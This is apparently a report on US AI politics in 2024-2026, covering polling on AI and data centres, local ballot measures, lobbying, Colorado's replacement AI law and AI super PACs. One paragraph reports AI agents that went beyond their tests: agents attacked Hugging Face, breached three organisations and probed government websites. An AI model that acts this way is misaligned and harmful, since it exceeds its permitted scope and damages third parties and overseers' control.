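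In *The Public Doesn't Care About Your Tech Policy, And That's A Problem*, Stone (2024) writes that he spoke to nearly 100 politicians around the world. Most agreed that AI needed more transparency and accountability, but they often hesitated to act without clear signs of public pressure. Stone thinks Newsom turned down AI legislation in 2024 because Newsom saw no political reward in signing it. This is a guess about his motive, and he did sign other AI bills that year.

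### Five measures that disagree

In 2026 polls, the share of people for whom AI or data centres matter politically ranged from 1 to 56 percent. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, and Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters to rate 16 topics before the midterms. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives figures from AP-NORC and a second Gallup survey. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports the NBC News exit poll.

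| Survey (2026) | What people answered | Result for AI or data centres | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, March to September | Name the most important problem, with no list | 1 percent or less (advances in computers and technology) | Economic problems, 28 to 38 percent |
| Gallup, October | Rate each issue's importance to their vote | 30 percent "extremely important" (data-centre construction) | Iran war, 47 percent |
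| AP-NORC, October | Say which issues matter most to their vote | 35 percent (AI) | Economy, 85 percent |
| Pew Research Center, before the midterms | Rate each of 16 topics | 44 percent "very important" (AI) | Economy, 84 percent |
| NBC News exit poll, November | Say how far an issue affected their vote for Congress | 56 percent "crucial" or "major" (data centres) | Cost of living, nearly 90 percent |

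Much of the difference comes from how many issues a person may pick. The answers to Gallup's open question added up to 133 percent in September, so the average person named about 1.3 problems. Pew's "very important" figures add up to 823 percent, so the average voter gave that rating to about eight of the 16 topics. AI came eleventh, at 44 percent. Because voters could give the rating to as many topics as they liked, 44 percent is a generous estimate of the share who would base their vote on AI.

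The open-ended question, by contrast, can understate concern about AI, so Gallup's 1 percent is closer to a minimum. Someone who blames a data centre for a higher electricity bill may well answer "the cost of living", and someone who fears losing a job to AI may answer "unemployment". Gallup also has no separate category for AI.

The surveys also ask about different things. Nazzaro and Frazin describe the exit-poll item as being about data centres, while Truthout's *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* (2026) describes it as being about data centres and AI. Either way, the 56 percent includes people who were thinking about water, noise and power bills. Only 23 percent chose "crucial", and the other 33 percent chose "major". Trish (2026) adds in *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities* that about two-thirds of the 56 percent were Democrats, and advises caution with exit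 polls in general. Many of those Democrats would have voted for their party whatever its position on data centres.

Other issues mattered more to the same electorate. The table's cost-of-living figure comes from The Standard's *Top takeaways from the US midterm elections*, which reports that SSRS ran the exit polls for a group of news organisations. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but "not the most crucial issue". This probably doesn't independently confirm NBC's figure, since the networks shared the polling. In the AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 voters, more than half called government corruption crucial to their vote, according to Boston 25 News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026).

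People can hear more about one issue and still rate another higher. In a June survey by the consultancy Narrative Strategies (2026), 48 percent of registered voters had recently heard a lot about AI and 36 percent had heard a lot about health care costs. Yet health care scored 24 points higher than AI in Pew's ratings and 34 points higher in AP-NORC's.

### What changed between 2024 and 2026

Stone reported in late 2024 that fewer than 0.5 percent of Americans named the effects of new technology as the country's most important problem. Gallup's comparable figure for September 2026 was 1 percent. Salience has hardly risen by this measure, the only one here that covers both years.

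Other evidence points to a larger change, mostly over data centres. After the off-year elections of November 2025, Fortune (2025) noted that no exit poll had yet shown whether people voted with data centres in mind. A month later, Fortune (2025) linked the centres' demand for electricity to higher household bills and reported that this had helped Democrats win in Virginia and New Jersey. In April 2026, Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* listed at least five local measures for the year. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) gives Ballotpedia's November count as at least 50.

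AI agents also caused a series of security incidents that year. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September after agents probed US government websites.

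A Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit (2026) attributes the growth in public concern over the year to both the data-centre backlash and the hacks. Data centres probably did more to make AI an election issue. Voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, had approved a restriction on tax incentives for large developments by April, three months before the attack on Hugging Face. The hacks also had little visible effect on Gallup's monthly figures, where the technology category was at 1 percent in April, below half a percent from May to July, and at 1 percent again in August and September.

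### Data centres as a test case

Opposition to data centres, which house the computers that run AI, is intense as well as broad. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll reported by EconoTimes, 72 percent of adults opposed an AI data centre in their community and 21 percent supported one. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), by academic survey researchers, describes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 76 percent of Democrats, 67 percent of independents and 52 percent of Republicans opposed one.

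When Pew asked registered voters how they felt about political leaders who support building data centres nearby, 43 percent disliked this a lot and 3 percent liked it a lot. In the invented example, opponents of the AI bill won because they cared more. But on data centres, the larger side also has more people who care strongly, so a politician gains nothing by siding with the minority.

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them (*Data Centers on the Ballot*, National Law Review). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 800 people where a project was already in progress and local leaders argued that restrictions would cut revenue. Trish puts the average margin for restrictions at 49 points. Bans on new data centres passed with 77 percent of the vote in strongly Republican Edgewater,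 Florida, and 82 percent in strongly Democratic Alhambra, California.

Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that more than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives. It also cites an estimate by Data Center Resistance, a campaign group, that technology companies and their allies outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to 1. If that is even roughly right, spending had little effect once voters were paying attention and could decide the issue themselves.

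Few people voted on the measures, however. *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*, by Slade, Stockton and colleagues and published by an advocacy outlet, counts 265,967 votes in all, about the turnout in one House district in a busy midterm year. Communities also had to get a measure onto the ballot first. Ballotpedia reports that a judge in Independence, Missouri, ruled that residents could not force a referendum on tax incentives for a data centre. In Joplin, Missouri, campaigners collected about 2,800 of the 5,000 signatures they needed. A proposed statewide ban in Ohio on data centres that use more than 25 megawatts did not qualify for 2026.

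Many of the new rules are also limited. The most common approach was to cap power demand, typically at 25 megawatts, and some moratoria last only 180 days. One of the strictest measures is a ten-year ban in Kansas on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). State law often protects projects that already have approval. Ohio has more than 200 projects planned or under construction, and those with permits will largely go ahead, according to WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026).

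The Washington Post, quoted in The Week's *Data centers*, concluded that voters were only "demanding better terms". That fits the temporary and conditional measures, but 11 Ohio municipalities passed outright bans.

Officials who faced no ballot measure changed course too. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had called his state the "epicenter of AI development" in 2025. In 2026 he announced that Texas would stop issuing new permits for data centres, although the advocacy group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some. In Ohio, the Republicans' Senate campaign committee called data centres an "anchor" around the neck of Senator Jon Husted and warned in a memo that if he lost and data centres got the blame, other politicians would "not go near the next one". Abbott and Husted both lost their elections.

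The evidence that data centres decided races for office is weaker than the evidence from the local measures. In the August survey, 48 percent of people who opposed data centres planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25 percent for the Republican. The link remained after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographic traits, but people may have adopted the view of a candidate they already liked. CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area and still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans.

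### Why frontier safety rules are a harder cause

A data centre has an address, residents can see and hear it, and a town can restrict it with one vote. Rules for frontier models concern disasters that have not happened, they take several paragraphs to explain, and no town can adopt them on its own. Tamilla Triantoro of Quinnipiac University said, "AI faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address," but most voters could not name an address for a frontier model.

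Opposition to data centres also stems mostly from concerns other than AI. When the August survey asked people to explain their views in their own words, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility costs. Only 13 percent expressed broad distrust of AI or its industry. CBS News found that voters who think AI does more harm than good oppose data centres in their community, so the two concerns overlap. But a vote for a 25-megawatt cap is weak evidence of whether that voter wants safety audits, and a legislator could satisfy most of these complaints without regulating AI models.

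#### Which messages make people act

Trippenbach and colleagues tried to find out which AI risks would move people to sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk (the danger of human extinction), inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Respondents therefore had to choose between messages, whereas voters could rate every item on Pew's list highly.

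Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Messages about children also scored well, and their scores varied least from one message to another. Existential risk came last overall, ranking fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24 and last or second to last in most other groups. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to relate to a danger nobody has experienced.

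The scores are relative, so the message in last place may still have moved people. The researchers did not check whether anyone went on to sign or call. In their focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to them with politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. Three of the four researchers work for a foundation or agency that makes campaigns, and the paper argues for a mobilisation strategy, so other groups should repeat the test.

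Trippenbach and colleagues hope that worry about jobs and children will build demand for wider rules on AI, including its most extreme risks, but their message test does not show that it will. They report that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers covered suicides linked to chatbots. The chatbot bill that Newsom signed that year did not cover frontier models, and so far attention to one harm from AI seems to lead to rules on that harm rather than wider ones.

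### The case against raising salience

Anton Leicht argues in *Seductive Salience* that advocates of AI regulation should be wary of public attention even when the public agrees with them. Politicians tie a salient issue to causes they already support. A critic of corporate power will present AI as a case of corporate greed, and a politician worried about unemployment will blame AI for job losses, whatever their cause. Support for a bill then depends more on the economy and the day's news than on whether the bill would work.

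He does think salience works well for blocking measures and for passing large ones that insiders would never agree on, such as redistribution to people who lose their jobs. His main example is the proposed 2025 moratorium on state AI laws. Its opponents ranged from Nashville musicians to people who fear human extinction, and they only had to agree on opposing it. He argues that the same coalition has little common ground now that the question is what to enact.

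He thinks a frontier safety law that is only roughly right could do harm, for instance by pushing companies to use powerful models only internally. He would rather have industry and safety advocates settle such rules before the public takes much interest. As an example of the danger, he cites a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, which he considers ineffective and almost certain to fail. He blames safety advocates for encouraging its sponsors.

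The data-centre measures partly support him. Voters were able to stop or cap construction, but a cap on electricity demand does not make AI models safer. The National Law Review notes that existing centres will face less new competition and may charge higher rents, so some of the gains will go to the companies voters were angry with.

Culpepper's work suggests a strong objection, because business usually wins the kind of quiet bargaining that Leicht recommends. Leicht replies that advocates of regulation are well funded and already have access to policymakers, unlike the underdogs in older fights over tobacco. He also warns companies that refusing to compromise gives their opponents a strong reason to stir up public anger, which may lead to harsher laws. He admits that his approach delays the public's say, but argues that elected representatives should have a chance to work out a solution,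 on which voters can then judge them.

Negotiations that few voters followed produced frontier AI laws in California and New York, so quiet bargaining can succeed. But both states dropped the release ban along the way. Leicht's strategy of quiet bargaining is reasonable for someone who thinks disclosure and audits are enough for now, but there is less reason to expect it to produce limits that the companies would resist.

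### Whether attention has produced law

Public attention to data centres has led to local laws restricting them. Truthout reports that more than 500 jurisdictions had adopted bans or moratoria before the November votes. Results at state level have been mixed. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, and MultiState reports that campaigners around the country then turned to ballot measures.

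The closest federal example is December's permitting law, which has a provision addressing one of the voters' main complaints, data centres' electricity costs. The law came a month after the election, so public pressure may have influenced it, but the timing does not prove that it did.

Rules on frontier models have followed a different path. Newsom and Hochul signed SB 53 and the RAISE Act in 2025, when AI was barely a voting issue, so salience can hardly explain those laws. Illinois legislators passed their audit requirement in May 2026, before the summer's hacks. California's two September laws came after the hacks but impose no audits on developers. Trahan began revising the FRONTIER Act after the midterms, but her party's new House majority gave her more bargaining power regardless of what voters thought of AI.

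The members of Congress elected in November had not taken their seats by early December, so it is too soon to say whether the year's attention will affect frontier policy. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Joe Biden, told Bloomberg that members would now fear voters on this issue more than they feared pro-AI spending. For that to be true of frontier safety, many more people would have to base their votes on it than the 2026 polls can confirm.

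## Lobbying: how companies shape bills before and after they pass

Few voters follow frontier AI bills closely, so legislators learn the details mainly from people paid to follow them, most of whom work for companies. Lobbying is any attempt to influence officials directly, whether with evidence, draft wording or warnings about what a bill would do. Its effect on what AI laws require is easier to see than its effect on whether they pass, though critics of the AI industry often cite it as the main reason popular rules fail.

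### Why a small group can beat a large one

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that people who share an interest often fail to act on it, because each can benefit without helping. Safer AI systems would benefit people who never wrote to their representative as much as those who did. One more letter hardly changes the outcome, so each person has a reason to leave the work to others.

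A hypothetical safety law would cost six companies $10 million a year each and give 260 million adults benefits worth $600 million a year in total. The benefits are ten times the costs, but each adult gains only about $2.30 a year. If one company could lower the law's chance of passing by 30 percentage points with a $2 million campaign, it could expect to save $3 million in the first year. The campaign would be worth paying for even if the other five companies contributed nothing. No adult has a comparable reason to spend even an hour on the law. Philanthropists concerned about AI risk can partly solve this problem by funding campaigns on the public's behalf, and many advocacy groups survive on such funding.

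The political scientist James Q. Wilson, in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits each fall on a few people or many. The table applies his four categories to AI.

| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
|---|---|---|
| Costs fall on a few | Interest-group politics: music publishers against AI companies over copyright | Entrepreneurial politics: safety rules for frontier developers |
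| Costs fall on many | Client politics: tax breaks for data centres | Majoritarian politics: a tax-funded scheme to retrain workers |

Wilson thought that safety rules and similar laws can pass despite concentrated opponents when an activist, journalist or legislator turns a scandal into public pressure, as Ralph Nader did with car safety in the 1960s. But once a law passes, the public soon loses interest while the companies still have to comply with it, so they have a second chance to weaken it.

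The proposed 2025 moratorium on state AI laws seems to fit the pattern of client politics only partly. AI companies stood to gain and the costs would have fallen on the public at large, but the moratorium also had concentrated opponents in the governors and attorneys general who would have lost power.

### What disclosure records count

Federal lobbyists must file quarterly reports that name their clients and the issues they worked on. In *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O’Grady (2026) searched these reports for mentions of AI, data centres and self-driving vehicles. They work for Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants stricter AI rules.

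| Federal lobbying on AI issues | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbyists | 1,332 | 2,210 | 3,101 | 3,570 |
| Share of all federal lobbyists | 11% | 17% | 24% | 26% |
| Clients | 304 | 594 | 821 | 1,024 |
| Lobbyist-client pairs | 1,672 | 3,555 | 4,792 | 6,110 |

The last row counts a lobbyist once for each client. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82 percent of these lobbyist-client pairs in 2025, and the US Chamber of Commerce alone had 91 AI lobbyists. OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics, found 774 organisations lobbying on AI that year, according to Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*. That is about a quarter fewer than Public Citizen counted.

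Spending has grown too. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that outside lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025 and nearly $300 million since the start of 2023. Oprysko (2026), in *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*, reports more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36 percent from a year earlier. That growth rate implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, more than the record $37.2 million that Bloomberg Government reported for the last quarter of that year. The two analyses evidently use different counting methods, so their figures can't be combined into one trend.

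Issue One's *Big Tech Spends Millions to Buy Influence in Washington* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI had no federal lobbyists four years earlier. Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top* puts 2025 lobbying spending at nearly $3 million for OpenAI and $3.1 million for Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

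Reported lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia in the third quarter of 2026 varies by source. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the total at about $7.5 million. The companies' own filings, as listed in Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), add up to $5.79 million, with $2.15 million from Nvidia, $2.11 million from Anthropic and $1.53 million from OpenAI. Infobae attributes the difference to accounting methods, though this doesn't explain why POGO's total is higher. Meta spent $5.9 million, more than any of the three, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

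These figures are too high in some ways and too low in others. Filers do not have to divide their spending by issue, so a report that mentions AI once may be mostly about taxes. Many clients want to sell AI to the government and have no interest in stopping regulation. Coretsu, a start-up that sells AI tools to the government, was one of the biggest spenders on outside lobbying firms in early 2026, paying five of them $610,000. Lockheed Martin's filings list AI alongside hypersonic missiles and the F-35 aircraft.

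Lobbying figures can also be too low. Bloomberg Government's fee totals leave out companies' own staff lobbyists. Federal reports omit advisers who do not register as lobbyists, and they do not cover state lobbying, which matters more for the laws that have passed. Tanglis and O'Grady add that keyword searches miss clients who write "energy infrastructure" when they mean data centres.

Civil society groups have much less to spend on lobbying than companies do. Truthout reports that the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, which lobbies on algorithmic bias among other subjects, spent $1.8 million on all federal lobbying in 2025. Microsoft spent $10.1 million. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". This is an exaggeration, since POGO notes that some companies favour more oversight.

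### Five ways to shape a bill

Disclosure reports give the subject of a meeting but not what anyone said there. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws instead on 17 interviews held in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Most interviewees were American, and none then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI models. The paper studies regulatory capture, which it defines as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence.

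Interviewees named agenda-setting as an important channel of influence in 15 of the 17 interviews, advocacy (such as private meetings and events) in 13, influence over academic research in 10, companies' control over information in 9, and donations and gifts in only 4. Most interviewees worried that regulatory capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed the popular theory that big companies want strict rules to keep out smaller rivals, and two of them doubted that it applied.

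Most interviewees did not think that American AI policy had already been captured. The counts show how often experts mentioned a channel of influence, not how often it changed a law. The sample was small and did not include the companies' perspective, and the interviews took place before any state had passed a frontier AI law. The findings are more useful for identifying which channels to investigate than for measuring their influence.

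#### Setting the agenda

Agenda-setting means influencing which problems and solutions officials consider. Some interviewees feared that companies' voluntary safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, would become the starting point for legislation. California's SB 53 later took roughly this form. Wei and colleagues point out that self-regulation can often be beneficial. A law of this kind is also easier to pass and to comply with, but it leaves the company to decide how much risk is acceptable.

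Interviewees also said that companies pushed for rules on particular uses of AI instead of on general-purpose models. Newsom made a similar argument when he vetoed SB 1047, though he may have reached that view on his own. This kind of influence is the hardest to study because there is no record of bills that were never drafted.

#### Supplying expertise

A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to argue in the "technical weeds", where they have data their critics lack. The staffer also said that witnesses from a cryptocurrency exchange mixed useful information with points that served the company.

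Companies also hire people who know how Congress works. A top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum.

In theory, ordinary people can supply information too, through public consultations. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) studied whether submissions to one AI consultation in each of three countries changed policy. Australia received 510 submissions, the United States 326 and Colombia 73, in each case from far less than 0.01 percent of the population.

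- **United States.** In early 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for comments on AI models with publicly available weights. Its notice contained nine main questions and 52 sub-questions. Individuals sent 74 percent of the comments and firms 9 percent. The final report did not explain how the comments had affected it.
- **Colombia.** The science ministry released a draft AI roadmap two days before a consultation that lasted just over a week. It published the final version six days after the consultation closed, with the same structure and no marked changes. The ministry told the researchers that it had incorporated relevant comments.
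- **Australia.** The government took comments for two months and held roundtables and a virtual town hall. Its response matched public concerns to planned measures, including a temporary expert group, which many submissions had asked for in some form.

Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments changed policy in response. That seems too harsh on Australia, where their own evidence links the expert group to the submissions. A government can also agree with commenters without saying so. The NTIA's report advised against restricting open models for the time being, which is what many of the anonymous American commenters wanted. Commenters are also not a cross-section of the public, so ignoring them would not necessarily mean ignoring majority opinion. In the American consultation, individuals outnumbered companies eight to one, which suggests that companies' influence doesn't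 come from the number of comments they submit.

#### Drafting and amending text

A company can try to change one clause of a bill without opposing the whole bill. One interviewee said companies had tried to weaken the European Union's AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising the computing threshold for its strictest requirements. In California, Anthropic suggested amendments that softened SB 1047 before its final votes.

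Anthropic's lobbying filing for the third quarter of 2026 lists AI provisions in a child safety bill, export controls, and a proposal to make data-centre companies cover electricity costs that households now pay, according to Infobae. OpenAI's lists oversight frameworks and antitrust protection for companies that share information with competitors. Neither filing includes the wording the company asked for, so outsiders usually cannot trace a change in a bill to whoever wanted it.

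#### Threatening to leave

Companies often warn that a strict law would drive them out of a state or country. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act. Two days later he said OpenAI had no plans to leave.

Threats to leave a state over an AI law are easy to make and hard to check before the law takes effect. Moving a headquarters does not help much if the law applies to anyone who does business in the state, as Colorado's does. To avoid the law, a company would have to give up its customers there. A threat to expand elsewhere is more believable, and a governor may reasonably worry about losing those future jobs.

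#### Going to court

A company that loses in the legislature can ask a judge to block the law. It then has to persuade one court instead of a majority of legislators, and public opinion has no formal role in the court's decision. A lawsuit can also affect negotiations over the law long before a ruling, because nobody knows whether the law will survive. Colorado legislators replaced the state's first AI law while it was under this kind of pressure.

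### Colorado's first AI law and its replacement

On 17 May 2024 Colorado became the first state to enact a comprehensive AI law. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026), it covered "high-risk" systems, meaning AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, important decisions about people in areas such as jobs, lending, housing and health care. It mainly required reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which is unlawful unequal treatment caused by an AI system.

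Governor Jared Polis had doubts when he signed Colorado's AI law, and legislators began trying to amend it soon afterwards. Ballard Spahr's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that these attempts spanned two years and three legislative sessions. In August 2025, after failing to agree on a new text, legislators moved the start date from February to 30 June 2026.

In the spring of 2026 xAI and the Justice Department challenged the 2024 law in federal court. On 27 April the court issued a temporary restraining order blocking enforcement, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). The order did not settle whether the law was valid. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026) reports that Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, also said he would not enforce the law that summer. Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May, weeks before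 the 2024 law was due to start. Morrison Foerster (2026) notes that the 2024 law will therefore never take effect.

The new law is about notice and documentation. It applies to automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people.

| | 2024 act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Yes | Removed |
| Risk-management programme | Required | Removed |
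| Impact assessment every year | Required | Removed |
| Notice to consumers and documentation | Required | Kept as the core of the law |
| Small businesses that use AI | Exempt from some duties | No exemption |
| Contracts that shift liability for a party's own discrimination | No rule | Void |
| Private lawsuits under the law | No | No |
| Start date | Never took effect | 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it |

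DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Colorado's new AI law drops the duty to prevent discrimination. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that it also drops the requirements for risk programmes and yearly assessments and adds a rule on contracts. Wilson Sonsini's *Colorado Legislature Repeals and Replaces Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that neither the old law nor the new one lets individuals sue, and that the attorney general enforces the new one. All three firms advise businesses, but their accounts of what changed agree.

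#### Was the first law unworkable?

Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* (2026) reports that supporters of the replacement argued the 2024 act would impose heavy costs on companies with employees or customers in Colorado, and that many in the technology industry warned firms would avoid the state. Compliance can be difficult because an employer that buys hiring software usually cannot see how the developer trained it, and so may be in a poor position to judge whether it discriminates. Statisticians have also shown that common measures of fairness can conflict. For example, a hiring tool whose scores are equally accurate for two groups may still wrongly reject qualified people from one group more often. If a law requires reasonable care without choosing a measure, companies cannot be sure what a court will accept.

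A notice requirement is much easier to comply with. It can also help people who may not know that software influenced a decision about them. Companies remain liable under ordinary discrimination law, and the new rule on contracts stops a company from passing the cost of its own discrimination to someone else.

No company ever had to comply with the 2024 act, so nobody tested whether it was unworkable. Instead of replacing the act, legislators could have named an acceptable fairness measure or put most of the testing duty on developers. The replacement drops the exemption for small firms, so relief for them cannot have been the only aim, although a lighter duty is easier to apply to everyone.

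Large majorities of Americans favour government tests and audits of AI that makes critical decisions. Colorado's 2024 act fell short of both because it required companies to assess themselves, and the law that replaced it in 2026 widened the gap.

Lobbying is probably partly responsible for this. Taft describes the replacement as the result of several years of negotiation between business interests and groups that wanted more regulation. The restraining order weakened the consumer groups' position, because without a deal they would have had a law that nobody could enforce for the time being. The industry's most effective move may have been delaying the law's effective date until a friendlier federal government could help attack it.

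### Does lobbying explain the gap?

The best evidence on lobbying as a whole suggests that it influences policy less than one might expect from the amount spent. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues followed 98 federal issues over four years. They found the issues by asking a random sample of registered lobbyists what they were working on, which avoided picking only famous fights. On most of the issues, policy did not change. The side with more money, staff or well-connected lobbyists was only slightly more likely to get what it wanted.

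One reason for the weak link between spending and winning is that each side is usually mixed, so a rich company often faces other rich companies. The researchers also thought that existing rules already reflected earlier victories by wealthy interests, which mostly had to defend what they had. The weak link therefore does not show that money is harmless.

The advantage of the status quo explains why Congress has passed no general AI statute, which suits companies that want no rules. It also explains why Congress failed twice in 2025 to override state AI laws, even though many of the same companies wanted it to. Preemption of state laws was one of the dominant lobbying subjects that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026), so it should have had a good chance if spending decided outcomes.

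AI companies also disagree with one another. OpenAI and Anthropic took opposite sides on the final version of SB 1047, though both later supported the annual audits in Illinois's SB 315. On copyright, Bloomberg Government found that the Recording Industry Association of America paid outside lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025 to protect music from AI companies, about as much as Nvidia paid its outside lobbyists. ASCAP, which represents songwriters and publishers, paid outside lobbyists more than Anthropic did. When opponents have money and a direct stake, AI companies face roughly the interest-group politics that Wilson described.

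Business has also lost to opponents with much less money. Connecticut's governor signed SB 5 after a technology trade group asked him to veto it, and voters approved almost all of the November 2026 measures on data centres despite heavy spending against them.

The rise in AI lobbying was partly a response to the threat of regulation. The number of AI lobbyists was flat from 2020 to 2022, and Congress passed no general AI law in those years either. Companies hired more lobbyists once proposals became serious. Joseph Hoefer, whose firm lobbies for Amazon and Waymo, told Oprysko that a year earlier companies had been lobbying on AI "in the abstract", and that there were now real government actions. Comparing the number of lobbyists with a list of failed bills therefore can't show whether lobbying caused the failures.

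Lobbying explains the content of AI laws better than it explains their absence. Companies asked for a softer standard in SB 1047, and legislators adopted one. Business groups argued that California was not ready for mandatory audits, and a committee repeated the argument. In both cases a specific request came before a specific change, although officials may also have found the request convincing.

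The strongest remaining argument that lobbying causes federal inaction is that it works before a bill exists, by persuading officials that a strict rule is not worth proposing. Baumgartner and colleagues studied issues that lobbyists were already working on, so their method could miss rules that nobody proposed, and disclosure reports miss them too.

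## Campaign money: the AI super PACs of 2026

Lobbyists try to persuade legislators, and campaign donors can also reward or punish them at the next election. In 2026 two rival networks each spent tens of millions of dollars on elections, one to promote light federal rules for AI and the other to promote stricter ones. Both worked mainly through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them.

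### How a threat can work without changing many votes

A single-issue super PAC can influence legislators by defeating only a few opponents, as long as the others believe they could be next. Suppose, using invented figures, that a group can afford to attack five sponsors of an AI safety bill, and that each attack lowers the target's chance of re-election by 20 percentage points. With 100 sponsors, each has a one-in-twenty chance of being attacked and an expected loss of one point, but with only five sponsors, each expects to lose all 20. The threat to each sponsor is strongest while a bill has few supporters, and this may keep the bill from gaining more.

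Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a technology trade group, said the AI networks' strategies were "partly about sending a signal to other politicians" (Rogelberg 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

Advertisements aimed at politicians need not mention AI. Before a Republican primary in Texas in March 2026, a super PAC in the network that favors light AI regulation promoted Chris Gober as a "Trump conservative" and "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the advertisement cost about $372,000 and mentioned technology investment that would "defeat China" but did not explicitly refer to AI. Gober, who won the nomination, knew who had paid for the advertisement, though voters learned almost nothing from it about his views on AI.

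Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, is the model for this kind of spending. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that in 2024 Fairshake built a very large fund, punished candidates who opposed the rules the industry preferred, and supported allies or possible allies in both parties. Sledge says it spent tens of millions of dollars that year, while an article republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu, a California Democrat, puts the figure at $200 million. Marketplace's *The rise of the pro-AI PAC* (2025) cites Public Citizen's finding that the crypto industry supplied nearly half of all corporate money in the 2024 election. In July 2025 Congress passed the GENIUS Act, a law on dollar-linked digital tokens that much of the industry wanted. Trump had also campaigned as a friend of crypto, so the law cannot be credited to donors alone.

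Crypto was an easier cause than AI because politicians who sided with Fairshake risked angering few voters. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, notes that only a small minority of Americans own any cryptocurrency, while the AI industry faced growing public anger.

### The two networks

Leading the Future launched in August 2025. It wants a single national framework for AI, with light rules, instead of separate state laws. It has a super PAC for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans, and a nonprofit arm that can run issue ads without naming its donors. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and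 his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million.

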